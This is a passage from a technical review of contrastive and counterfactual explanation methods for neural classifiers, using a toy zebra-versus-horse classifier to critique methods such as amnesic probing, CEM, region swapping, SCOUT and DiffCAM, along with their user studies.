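| Before projection | (2, 1, 1) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
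| After projection | (0, 0.16, −0.12) | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.12 |

The projection removes body shape, and zebra's logit still exceeds horse's by 1. Both logits fall by 5.4, although Jacovi and colleagues write that discarding the other directions doesn't influence them. Elephant now ranks above horse, so the projected features are useful only for comparing zebra with horse.

The projection does not yet say which words mattered. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues change the input or the features and measure how much the fact's share of the two probabilities falls:

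$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}}$$

Here $p$ is a probability before the change and $q$ is the same probability after it. We can test a word by replacing it with a mask. The next table shows the result of setting each feature of the toy classifier to zero. Zebra starts with a share of 0.731 against horse and 0.953 against elephant.

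| Feature removed | Fall in zebra's share against horse | Fall in zebra's share against elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 0 | 0.222 |
| Stripes | 0.684 | 0.453 |
| Plain hide | −0.251 | −0.041 |

Reading down a column ranks the features for one foil, and reading across a row ranks the foils for one feature. The row for stripes, for example, shows which class the classifier uses the stripes against most. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a sensitive feature such as gender may find the row ranking more useful, because it shows which decisions the feature affects.

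The projection does not change any number in this table. The fact's share depends only on the difference between the two logits, which the projection preserves exactly, so masking a word and then projecting gives the same $\delta$ as masking the word alone. The contrast in these rankings therefore comes entirely from comparing two probabilities and ignoring the rest, even though the projection is the most distinctive part of the method.

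### Planted words, overlap and negation

The first experiments use natural language inference, a task with three classes. The classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral. The RoBERTa classifier was right 90.1% of the time on MultiNLI, a standard collection of such pairs.

Jacovi and colleagues first checked whether their method could find evidence they had planted in the data. In one version, they put "Indeed," before every hypothesis labeled entailment and "Though," before all the others, then trained a classifier on the altered data. The first word perfectly separated entailment from the other two classes but did not help tell contradiction from neutral. A correct explanation should therefore rank that word first only when entailment is the fact or the foil. This happened in 98.45% of tests on a sample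 of 1,000 examples. When they planted words for contradiction and neutral instead, the figures were 96.9% and 96.1%.

The ranking of foils also passed. When this classifier predicted neutral, masking the planted word lowered neutral's share by 0.101 against entailment but by only 0.002 against contradiction. These are good results, though a word that always reveals the answer is much easier to find than the weak, overlapping clues in ordinary text.

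They then examined shortcuts earlier researchers had found in such classifiers. One is word overlap, where every content word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Another is negation in the hypothesis, which classifiers tend to associate with contradiction. A third is anything in the hypothesis that lets a classifier predict the label without using the premise.

To remove overlap, they used amnesic probing, which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept from $h$, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until no linear classifier can detect the concept. They removed the hypothesis-only clues the same way. The result for negation was inconclusive, so they rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand, changing "A man is moving on the water", for example, to "A man is not sitting still on the water".

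| Concept | Fact | Effect against entailment | Effect against contradiction | Effect against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Entailment | – | 0.006 | 0.433 |
| Hypothesis-only clues, MultiNLI | Entailment | – | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Hypothesis-only clues, SNLI | Entailment | – | 0.505 | 0.463 |
| Negation | Contradiction | 0.195 | – | 0.051 |

Overlap separates entailment from neutral but hardly from contradiction. This fits the classifier's predictions on examples with full overlap, which were 64.4% entailment, 29.2% contradiction and only 6.3% neutral. Someone who knew only that overlap is evidence for entailment might wrongly expect it to distinguish entailment from both neutral and contradiction.

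Negation separates contradiction from entailment more than from neutral. This is harder to explain by frequency, because the classifier predicted entailment and neutral for similar shares of the hypotheses with a negation (21.6% and 17.7%). The rewriting may also have contributed, because it changed more than the negation. For example, "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty", which has a different adjective and a weaker meaning. A control with a similar rewrite but no negation would help to separate the effect of the negation from that of the other changes.

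The hypothesis-only clues had little effect against either foil on MultiNLI but a large effect against both on SNLI, an older collection known to contain more of these clues. So a concept can have a large effect on a prediction without that effect being specific to one alternative.

Jacovi and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes on SNLI, using the correct label as the foil. In their four examples, the explanation without a foil highlighted the same words as one of the two contrastive explanations. They suggest the explanation without a foil might have an implicit one. That is plausible, but when there are only two possible foils, an explanation that combines them will quite often match the explanation for one of them.

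### Professions and gender

The biographies come from BIOS, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The RoBERTa classifier chose among 27 professions and was right 87.52% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues removed the gender concept by amnesic probing and measured the effect for every pair of professions. These five pairs had the largest effects.

| Fact | Foil | Effect of removing gender | Share of men, fact | Share of men, foil |
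|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Attorney | 0.804 | 9% | 62% |
| Professor | Teacher | 0.225 | 55% | 41% |
| Accountant | Psychologist | 0.108 | 63% | 37% |
| Nurse | Physician | 0.084 | 9% | 47% |
| Teacher | Poet | 0.072 | 41% | 53% |

For each pair, they also compared the direction $u$ with the direction that encodes gender. "Male" always favoured the profession with more men. This is fairly strong evidence that the classifier uses gender to choose between similar professions. A list of important words for "paralegal" might not show this. A larger difference in the share of men doesn't always mean a larger effect, though. The share of men differs much more between nurses and physicians than between professors and teachers, but the effect is less than half as large for nurses and physicians.

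Jacovi and colleagues also masked names and pronouns in the biographies. This reduced paralegal's share against attorney by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 80.4 points when they used amnesic probing to remove the gender concept. Masking may leave other signs of gender in the text. But amnesic probing removes every linear direction that correlates with gender, and since 91% of paralegals in the dataset are women, it could also remove some of the classifier's information about paralegals. Removing the same number of random directions would be only a partial check, because they would carry less information about professions.

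Masking names and pronouns shifted the choice between paralegal and composer by only 0.019 points, but the classifier may still use gender in that comparison. If masking lowers a profession's lead over a foil by 2 logits, the profession's share falls from 73% to 27% when the lead was 1, but by only 0.03 points when the lead was 10. The ranking therefore favours foils that were close to winning. That suits someone who wants to know which decisions could change, but the change in the logit difference would better measure how much evidence the names and pronouns provide.

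A similar problem affects an experiment that uses the projection on its own. Jacovi and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of all 27 professions changed when they kept only the part of the features along the direction between fact and foil. For paralegal, the change was 4.68 with attorney as the foil and 0.78 with surgeon. They infer that the contrast with attorney has little influence on predictions of paralegal. But the smaller the fact's lead over the foil, the smaller the projected features. In the zebra example, the narrow lead over horse left features of (0, 0.16, −0.12), which are too small to put any class far ahead. A large change could therefore simply reflect similar scores for the two professions.

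Amnesic probing removes only linear information, so if removing a concept changes nothing, one can conclude only that the last layer did not use it. An earlier layer may still have used it. The contrastive method also compares the fact with only one foil at a time. Jacovi and colleagues suggest projecting onto a space that covers several foils, but leave this to future work.

### From professions to words and image concepts

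A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier with one class for each of the tens of thousands of words or word pieces in its vocabulary. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show why one explanation per word is not very informative here. In their example, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to highlight "from", because the next word has to be a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" have the same ending. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", the important word was "dog". When they asked why it chose "barking" rather than "walking", the important word was "stop".

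To get these answers, they explain the difference between the model's outputs for the two words. One version multiplies the gradient of this difference by the numbers that represent each input word:

$$S_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q_{\text{target}} - q_{\text{foil}}\big) \cdot x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers for input word $i$, and $q$ is the model's output for a possible next word. A second version erases each input word and measures how much the target's lead over the foil falls. This measures the effect directly, but the model has to run again for every erased word, while the gradient needs only one backward pass. A third version uses only the size of the gradient and drops the sign. For zebra against horse it would give (0, 4, 3), so plain hide would look like a reason for choosing zebra.

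There are many possible foils, so it is useful to know which ones have the same explanation. Yin and Neubig took common words as targets, computed explanations against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences per target, and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When the target was "man", one group contained inanimate nouns such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". Grouping words by how similar their internal representations are in the model gave different results, so the groups probably reflect distinctions that the model has to make, such as gender or whether a noun refers to something alive.

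Visser and colleagues apply the pairwise question to images. Like Jacovi and colleagues, they compare a fact with a foil, but they find recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, so nobody has to define a concept and label examples of it first. The factorisation gives each pattern a strength of zero or more in each image.

They then use integrated gradients to divide the logit difference among the concepts, starting from an image with no concepts at all. Because only a linear layer follows the features, the result should be simple:

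$$\text{importance}_i = s_i \,\big(u^T v_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the image, $v_i$ is its pattern of features, and $u$ is again the difference between the two rows of weights. Suppose the photograph of the quagga-like animal contains two concepts, each with strength 1. One is a striped, horse-shaped front with the pattern (1, 1, 0), and the other is a plain, horse-shaped rear with the pattern (1, 0, 1).

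| Concept | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Zebra minus horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped front | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain rear | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The plain rear raises the zebra logit but favours horse in the comparison. The same is true of the beagle concept that favoured English foxhound. Since strengths are never negative, the sign of a concept's importance depends only on the weights and the pattern. Under this formula, a concept that favours foxhound over beagle in one photograph does so in every photograph where it appears.

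Visser and colleagues also tested whether the concepts that separate two classes are specific to that pair. They removed the two most important concepts and compared the change in the logit difference between the two classes with the change in the network's preference for a larger group, such as all dogs over everything else. For beagle and foxhound, the removal also considerably affected the preference for dogs in general. With more distant foils, the effect on the pair was larger relative to the effect on the group. This pattern held on average across 12 target classes from different parts of ImageNet.

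This is a reason to name such concepts carefully. A concept labelled "beagle rather than foxhound" may contain a lot of general dog evidence, even though the two breeds share most of it. The method also takes its concepts only from images of the target class, so the list may lack features typical of foxhounds but rare in beagles. This could hide some of the evidence for the foil. Visser and colleagues suggest using one set of concepts for all classes instead.

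### Contrast with another text instead of another class

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) uses "contrast" in a different sense. It explains the score of one class by contrasting the text with other texts. For a film review that a classifier has labelled negative, it takes the activations for each word and subtracts the activations of a reference review that scored below 0.001 for "negative". It then multiplies the result by the gradient of the negative score and by the attention the word received, and sums over all layers. The subtraction is meant to remove activations unrelated to the class.

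Among Van Bouwel and Weber's types of question, as Miller lists them, "Why is this a zebra rather than a horse?" compares two properties of one object, whereas "Why is this one a zebra, while that one is a horse?" compares two objects. Han and colleagues come closer to asking the second.

The answers can differ a lot. One possible reference is a photograph of an ordinary horse with the features (2, 0, 3), which the toy classifier gives a zebra probability of about 0.0001. Without the attention weights, the method multiplies the zebra weights by the differences between the two photographs, (0, 1, −2).

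| What the explanation compares | Body shape | Stripes | Plain hide | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and horse logits, same photograph | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Zebra logits of two photographs | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Body shape gets zero in the first row because the two classes give it the same weight, and in the second because the two animals have the same shape. Plain hide changes sign between the rows. It favours horse over zebra, but the quagga-like animal has less of it than the ordinary horse, so it counts towards zebra in the second row. A different reference photograph would give different numbers, even with the same classifier and the same photograph being explained.

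(The two kinds of contrast can occur together. A threshold of 0.001 suggests that the score is a probability, and the gradient of a probability already includes the other classes. With only two classes, a review that scores very low for "negative" must also score very high for "positive".)

Han and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters by removing the highest-ranked words first and measuring how far the probability of the class fell. On Amazon reviews, the score (higher is better) was 0.703 with references that scored low for the class, 0.513 with random references and 0.144 with references from the same class. The order was the same on three other collections. The low score for same-class references makes sense because subtracting another negative review removes much of what made the first one negative.

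The comparison with other methods, the best of which scored 0.560 on the Amazon reviews, is less convincing. Han and colleagues select their maps with nearly the same test that they use to evaluate the result. They compute one map per reference, remove its highest-ranked words one at a time, and average only the maps with an unusually large fall in probability. Applying the same selection to maps from the other methods would show how much of the advantage comes from subtracting the references.

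## Explanations by change: what is absent and what would have to differ

For the quagga-like animal, lowering stripes from 1 to just under 0.75 changes the toy classifier's prediction from zebra to horse. Unlike an attribution, the drop of 0.25 doesn't divide the present score among the features. Adding enough plain hide would also change the prediction to horse, so a question about change can have several correct answers.

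To answer such a question, a method has to search for a change and run the network on the result. The "counterfactual" map of Selvaraju and colleagues doesn't do this; it only reverses the sign of a gradient. The methods that do search differ mainly in which changes they allow.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine. A pertinent positive is the smallest set of features that must be present to justify a classification, and a pertinent negative is the smallest set that must stay absent because adding it would change the classification. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The first three symptoms fit both diseases, so the diagnosis depends on the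 absence of sputum and chills.

Their contrastive explanations method (CEM) finds each by solving an optimisation problem. Let $x_0$ be the input, $t_0$ its predicted class and $z_i(x)$ the score of class $i$ for an input $x$. For a pertinent negative, the method looks for an addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\, f^{\text{neg}}(\delta) + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x_0+\delta - \text{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

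$$f^{\text{neg}}(\delta) = \max\Big\{ z_{t_0}(x_0+\delta) - \max_{i \neq t_0} z_i(x_0+\delta),\; -\kappa \Big\}$$

The first term rewards additions that put some other class ahead of $t_0$, and the reward stops growing once that class leads by $\kappa$. The second term adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The third discourages large changes to any one feature. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the last term penalises results that don't look like real data. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ balance the terms.

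For a pertinent positive, $\delta$ is the part of the input that the method keeps. It may contain only what is already in $x_0$, and the loss now rewards keeping the predicted class ahead:

$$f^{\text{pos}}(\delta) = \max\Big\{ \max_{i \neq t_0} z_i(\delta) - z_{t_0}(\delta),\; -\kappa \Big\}$$

The size penalties stay the same, and the autoencoder term now applies to $\delta$ alone.

In the toy classifier, keeping a third of the stripes and removing everything else gives logits of 1 for zebra, −0.33 for horse and 0 for elephant. Zebra leads by 1, as it does in the full photograph. With $\kappa = 1$ and a penalty only on total size, this third of the stripes is the pertinent positive. It doesn't include body shape, although body shape contributes more than any other feature to the zebra logit. The result depends heavily on $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$, any amount of stripes on an otherwise empty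 input would be enough, however small.

A pertinent negative must be something that could be added to the input. Suppose the classifier has a fourth feature for a trunk, with weights of −2 for zebra, −2 for horse and 8 for elephant. The animal has no trunk, so the feature is zero and the logits don't change. Raising it to just over 0.3 makes the prediction elephant. The only other single addition that changes the prediction is a third more plain hide, which is a slightly larger change, so the absent trunk is the pertinent negative. Fading the stripes doesn't qualify because it removes something.

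An absent feature that supports a class is different from negative evidence, which is present and lowers the class's score. The plain hide in the photograph is negative evidence for zebra, while the absence of a trunk supports zebra. Weight times feature gives the trunk a contribution of zero to every class, so the attribution tables can't show that its absence matters.

Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why an input belongs to a class wants the evidence supporting that classification. They treat negative evidence as secondary because, unlike pertinent positives and pertinent negatives, it doesn't support the classification. I think this depends on the user. For example, someone who suspects that the animal is a horse would want to hear about the plain hide first.

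The user also doesn't choose the foil in CEM. Wang and Wang class the method as max contrast, but CEM's foil is the highest-scoring other class after the change, not before it. Horse is the runner-up in the original photograph, but the smallest addition that changes the prediction changes it to elephant. Replacing the inner maximum with the score of a named class would let the user ask about horse.

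### Digits, invoices and brain scans

The clearest results are on handwritten digits, where black pixels count as absent and a stroke counts as present. Dhurandhar and colleagues explained a network that classified 99.4% of test digits correctly. For one 3, the pertinent positive was a set of pixels that looked like a 3. The pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. In other examples, a horizontal line turned a 4 into a 9, and a few added strokes turned a 7 into a 9.

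They say that methods such as LRP don't identify what is missing, and their LRP maps leave the background neutral. But Bach and colleagues had found LRP relevance in the blank space above a 4, where a 9 would have a stroke. The difference may come from how each experiment encoded the black background. Under the basic LRP rule, a background pixel can get relevance only if its value isn't zero.

Absence is harder to define in a colour photograph. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common or the median pixel value as "no signal". For a photograph of a zebra, this choice seems arbitrary, because painting brown over the stripes replaces one pattern with another.

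The autoencoder made the digit explanations larger but easier to read, because they looked more like digits. A small piece of the tail was enough for the network to classify an image as a 2 without the autoencoder, so the thicker tail and extra part of the curve that the autoencoder added to the pertinent positive weren't necessary for the prediction.

The second experiment used a network that rated a company's invoices as low, medium or high risk. Most features were events that either had or hadn't occurred, so absence had a clear meaning. One invoice was low risk because the vendor was registered with the company and had a business identification number (the pertinent positive) and was not in a high-risk country (the pertinent negative). Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. When positively relevant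 features from LRP replaced the pertinent positives, they accepted 88.2%, a difference of 2.1 points, or about one invoice. The experts' approval of the pertinent negatives is the more useful result, because LRP has no equivalent to them.

The third experiment is much weaker. A single-layer network classified people as autistic or not from their brain connectivity, with about 61% accuracy. Dhurandhar and colleagues examined ten people, five of whom the network classified as autistic. CEM's pertinent positives mostly involved the brain's visual network in four of those five, while LRP found this pattern in only two. They take this as evidence that CEM identifies such patterns more reliably, but the difference is two people, and the network was often wrong. A single-layer network is also linear, so its weights already show exactly what each connection contributes.

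Across all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. This confirms that the search worked, but it is weak evidence of the explanations' quality, because the algorithm keeps only solutions that meet its class condition.

A search can also look for negative evidence by removing things instead of adding them. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* blurs small regions to raise the probability of a target class. At first, repeated runs on the same image gave different masks. The paper attributes this to the softmax, through which any class's logit can affect the target's probability. It therefore runs two separate searches, one focused on the target's logit and one on the other classes' logits. For a photograph with the target "mobile home", the first search blurred the windows and the second blurred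 parts of a truck. A single probability map would mix these two kinds of evidence. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, either search closed 45% to 49% of the gap between the top class's probability and 1, while blurring less than 4% of the image.

### Swapping regions with a real image

Another way to change a photograph is to replace parts of it with parts of a second photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with a query image that the network assigns to class $c$ and a "distractor" image that it assigns to the foil $c'$. They look for the fewest regions of the query to replace with regions of the distractor so that the prediction becomes $c'$.

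The swap takes place in the output of a convolutional layer, where each cell of a grid holds the features of one part of the image. If $f(I)$ and $f(I')$ are the features of the query and the distractor, the edited features are

$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Here $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells, so any of them can move to any position. The goal is to use as few 1s in $a$ as possible. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method tries each possible one-cell swap, keeps the one that raises the foil's log-probability most, and repeats until the prediction changes. On a 7 by 7 grid, the first step tests 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps.

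The effect of replacing part of an input depends on the replacement as well as on the part removed. In the version of the toy classifier where the animal's front and rear halves contribute to the three features, an ordinary horse has the features (2, 0, 3), and we assume each half supplies (1, 0, 1.5). Replacing the quagga-like animal's front half with a horse's changes the prediction to horse. Replacing its rear half instead raises zebra's lead from 1 to 3, because the original rear was suppressing the stripes feature and the horse's rear doesn't.

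Goyal and colleagues needed an average of 2.67 swaps for handwritten digits. For birds, they needed to swap 7.4 of the 49 cells when the foil was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one. The first region chosen was the same in 78% of comparisons between distractor images of one foil species, but in only 42% of comparisons between foil species. This is good evidence that the answer depends much more on the foil species than on which photograph of that species is used.

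The bird examples show only the first swap, which usually moves the prediction towards the foil without reaching it. Some swaps are also hard to interpret. In one, the distractor's long legs replaced the query bird's head. The two chosen regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, address this by requiring both regions to show the same kind of part and drawing on several distractor images. They report that their explanations are 27% more semantically consistent than those of a competing method, and that their search is about ten times as fast.

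### Marking differences without a search

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid the search by combining three heatmaps. For a predicted class $y^*$ and a foil $y^c$, their map is

$$d = a(h_{y^*}) \cdot \bar{a}(h_{y^c}) \cdot a(s), \qquad \bar{a} = \max(a) - a$$

The method multiplies three attributions. The first is for the probability of the predicted class. The second is for the foil, inverted so that it is large where the evidence for the foil is small. The third is for a confidence score $s$ and is meant to pick out regions where classification is easy. The product highlights only the regions where all three are large. The method then takes a real image of the foil class, repeats the calculation with the classes reversed, and shows the two highlighted regions side by side.

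Here is the calculation for zebra and horse, with the highest class probability as the confidence score and gradient times feature as the attribution.

| Map | Body shape | Stripes | Plain hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for zebra | 0.05 | 0.81 | −0.60 |
| Lack of evidence for horse | 0.54 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.05 | 0.81 | −0.60 |
| Product | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0 |

Only stripes remain, which is a reasonable answer to "why zebra rather than horse?". But the first and third rows are identical, because the highest class probability is the zebra probability. With this score, the third factor sharpens the map without adding information. Multiplying by it can also turn two negative values into a positive one unless the software removes negatives first. Wang and Vasconcelos got their best results with a different confidence score that does add information. It comes from a separate network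 trained to predict which images are difficult.

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the image with a group of reference images. Its motivating example is a classifier that uses reading and writing scores to predict whether students pass a language test. The classifier is more sensitive to writing, so a gradient attributes every failure to writing. For one failing student, whose writing score matches the average among students who pass but whose reading score is much lower than theirs, DiffCAM attributes the failure to reading.

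Let $z$ be the image's features averaged over the grid, $\hat\mu$ the mean of the same features in the reference group, and $S_v$ a matrix that records how the group varies around its mean. The weights for the channels are

$$w^* = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu)$$

and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, as in Grad-CAM. A difference counts for more if the reference group rarely varies in that way. Compared with horses that average (2, 0, 3), the quagga-like animal differs by (0, 1, −2). If the horses vary equally and independently in all three features, the weights are proportional to this difference, and plain hide has the largest. If the variance of plain hide is four times as large as the others, the weights become proportional to (0, 1, −0.5), and stripes matter most.

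The question an explanation answers depends on the reference group. Comparing a zebra with all the other classes together answers "why zebra?", and comparing it with horses alone answers "why not horse?". Comparing it with other zebras shows what is unusual about this one. Li and colleagues used this last kind of comparison to examine badly written zeros that a network had misread.

DiffCAM's formula never uses the classifier's last layer. Swapping that layer's zebra and horse weights would change the prediction to horse but leave the DiffCAM map the same. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because the method also works on networks without classes. For a classifier, though, the map shows how the image differs from others in the network's features, and some of those differences may have no effect on the prediction.

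Wang and Vasconcelos tested their method on bird photographs with labelled body parts. They counted an answer as correct if human annotations showed that the highlighted part differed enough between the two species. Li and colleagues used the same kind of test. The table gives results for ResNet-50.

| Method | Precision, random foil | Precision, similar foil | Same parts in both images, random foil | Same parts, similar foil |
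|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region swapping (Goyal and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| SCOUT | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DiffCAM | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The differences are small, and the scores for random foils may be close to chance. Wang and Vasconcelos counted the most dissimilar 80% of all combinations of a part and two species as correct, so picking parts at random should succeed roughly 80% of the time. The test also measures only whether the species differ at the highlighted part, not whether the network used it. SCOUT's clearest advantage is its speed of about 79 images per second on this network, compared with about one for region swapping.

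SCOUT and DiffCAM both describe their maps as counterfactual explanations, but neither checks that changing the highlighted region would change the prediction. The maps are closer to contrastive attributions. Putting the foil image's region into the query image, as Goyal and colleagues do, would test whether the maps also work as counterfactuals.

### When the smallest change is invisible

The main objection to explanations by change is that the smallest change may be invisible. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation and Auto-Adaptive Region Selection* (2025) describes the aim of this research as finding the smallest region that changes a decision, and gives adversarial attacks as an example. In the Grad-CAM test, an imperceptible change of this kind made the network classify the image of the boxer as an airliner. That change correctly answers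 "what would have to change?" but is useless to someone who wants to know which features the network uses to recognize a boxer.

Such changes exist because a photograph has so many pixels. If a network is roughly linear near an image, shifting every colour value by $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever reduces the predicted class's lead, reduces that lead by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the average absolute gradient is 0.01 and the lead is 10 logits, a shift of about 0.007 is enough to erase the lead, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

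Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks can add and remove at the same time, while each of their searches may only add or only remove. This restriction narrows the search but still allows a faint pattern of additions, so the autoencoder probably does more to keep the result realistic.

Wang and Vasconcelos wrote in 2020 that generated counterfactuals had worked only on simple images such as digits and faces. By 2024, a common complaint was that the methods changed too much of the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) imposes a stricter constraint by allowing changes only inside a region chosen in advance, which the user can also draw by hand. The method fills the region with new content using Schrödinger bridges, which are related to the diffusion models that generate images, and uses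 the classifier to guide the generation. For the quagga-like animal, a region over the front might produce fainter stripes, and one over the rear might produce more brown hide. If the prediction changes as intended, altering the region was sufficient to change it, but the original prediction may still have depended mostly on something outside the region.

Goyal and colleagues instead take every replacement from a real image. Each piece is realistic, but the combination may not be, because the network classifies a grid of spliced features that may not match any photograph. The composite pictures in their paper are only illustrations.

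All these replies add an assumption about what images should look like, so the explanation reflects that assumption as well as the classifier. This is usually worthwhile for someone who wants to understand a prediction, but less so for someone checking whether the classifier is safe to use. A classifier that reacts to an invisible pattern has a real weakness, and the assumption would hide it.

### How to change the input, and why this class

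Wang and Wang did not compare their weighted contrast with most of these methods. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Wang and Wang defended this during peer review by saying that the other methods explain how to change an input so that it falls into another class, while theirs explains why the input belongs to this class and not others. In their paper, Wang and Wang also object that generating new images requires complex models.

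The two questions are separate, but in a linear model with a named foil their answers largely agree. The gap between zebra and horse closes fastest along the difference between their weights, (0, 4, −3), with its signs reversed. The smallest change, measured as straight-line distance, lowers stripes by 0.16 and raises plain hide by 0.12, which brings both logits to 5.4. Jacovi and colleagues' projection keeps the same two features, with opposite signs. Both the attribution and the change leave out body shape, and in both, stripes favour zebra and plain hide favours horse.

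The answers start to differ when the search prefers to change few features. It would then lower only stripes, by 0.25, and the user would learn nothing about the plain hide, which contributes −3 to zebra's lead. The answers differ completely for the missing trunk, which contributes nothing to the present scores but is the easiest feature to add to change the prediction.

A heatmap and an explanation by change can also differ because several parts of an image can each be enough for a deep network's prediction. In a photograph of two zebras, either animal might be a pertinent positive, so neither is necessary. A heatmap for "why zebra rather than horse?" could reasonably mark only the clearer one, but making the network predict horse would probably require changing both.

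## What people do with contrastive explanations

Someone who reads "zebra rather than horse, because of the stripes" might use the explanation to predict the classifier's answer for the next photograph, to learn to tell zebras from horses, or to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A reader who has learned that the toy classifier relies on stripes could predict its answers well, but would still need to know something about animals to notice when it is wrong.

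### Predicting a language model's choice

Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations helped ten graduate students in machine learning predict GPT-2's choices. Students saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "actor" and "actress", and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, which gave 4,000 answers. For each pair, Yin and Neubig chose at random whether the student saw no explanation, an explanation of why the model predicted its word, or an explanation of why it predicted that word rather than the other. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the sentences, so students couldn't succeed just by picking the correct word.

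| Explanation | Correct predictions | Students called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input, one word | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, one word | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrast added about 1.5 points with each method. Yin and Neubig call this significant, using a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs, but the p-value of 0.050 is borderline. Each row of the table is based on 800 answers, so the contrastive explanations produced 25 more correct predictions out of 1,600. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would include zero, running from about −2 to +5 points.

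The source of the gain is also unclear. In the raw percentages, contrast helped when GPT-2 was wrong, by 2.5 points with one method and 5 with the other. But in the statistical model, the effect is positive when GPT-2 was right and slightly negative when GPT-2 was wrong.

Students called the contrastive erasure explanations useful far more often than the ordinary ones, although their predictions hardly improved. Hase and Bansal (2020) found a similar gap in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. People rated explanations that combined several methods among the best, but those explanations didn't clearly help them predict a model's behaviour.

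Hase and Bansal also recommend testing people on examples whose explanations they haven't seen, because an explanation can reveal the answer. Yin and Neubig deliberately showed students the explanation for the prediction they had to guess, arguing that highlighted words don't make it easy to guess. Even so, their test measures whether people can work back from an explanation to a prediction, not whether they have learned how GPT-2 will treat new sentences. The task also favoured contrastive explanations, because it named both words and so gave the students the same foil as the method, but the gain was still small.

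### Learning to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues used their region-swapping explanations to teach bird species to 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student practised on nine photographs of two species and then classified five new ones without help. The study compared three kinds of feedback after a wrong guess during practice: being told only that the answer was wrong, also seeing a Grad-CAM map, or seeing the regions that distinguished the correct species from the student's choice.

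Accuracy on the new photographs was 71.1% without explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 78.8% with the counterfactual regions. The order is promising, but the advantage of counterfactual regions over no explanation reached only an 87% confidence level, and their advantage over Grad-CAM only 51%. A gap this large over Grad-CAM would appear about half the time even if the two kinds of explanation were equally effective for teaching. Goyal and colleagues say the comparison needs further study.

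They also taught nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, who scored 72.4% with counterfactual regions and 61.7% without explanations. This small study had no Grad-CAM condition, so we can't tell whether the contrast raised the scores. People can also learn from highlights for a single class. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, found that learners who saw the parts of an image responsible for its label did better on new images, on average, than learners taught with existing methods.

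Wang and Vasconcelos objected that students in Goyal and colleagues' study could use cues outside the marked regions, and that the birds could be told apart by colour alone. For their own test of SCOUT, they chose two warblers that differ in more than colour and darkened everything outside the highlighted regions. Before the lesson, every student answered "don't know" to every question. After seeing ten pairs of photographs, students classified birds with 95% accuracy, compared with 60% when the highlighted regions were random and 77% when the whole photograph was visible.

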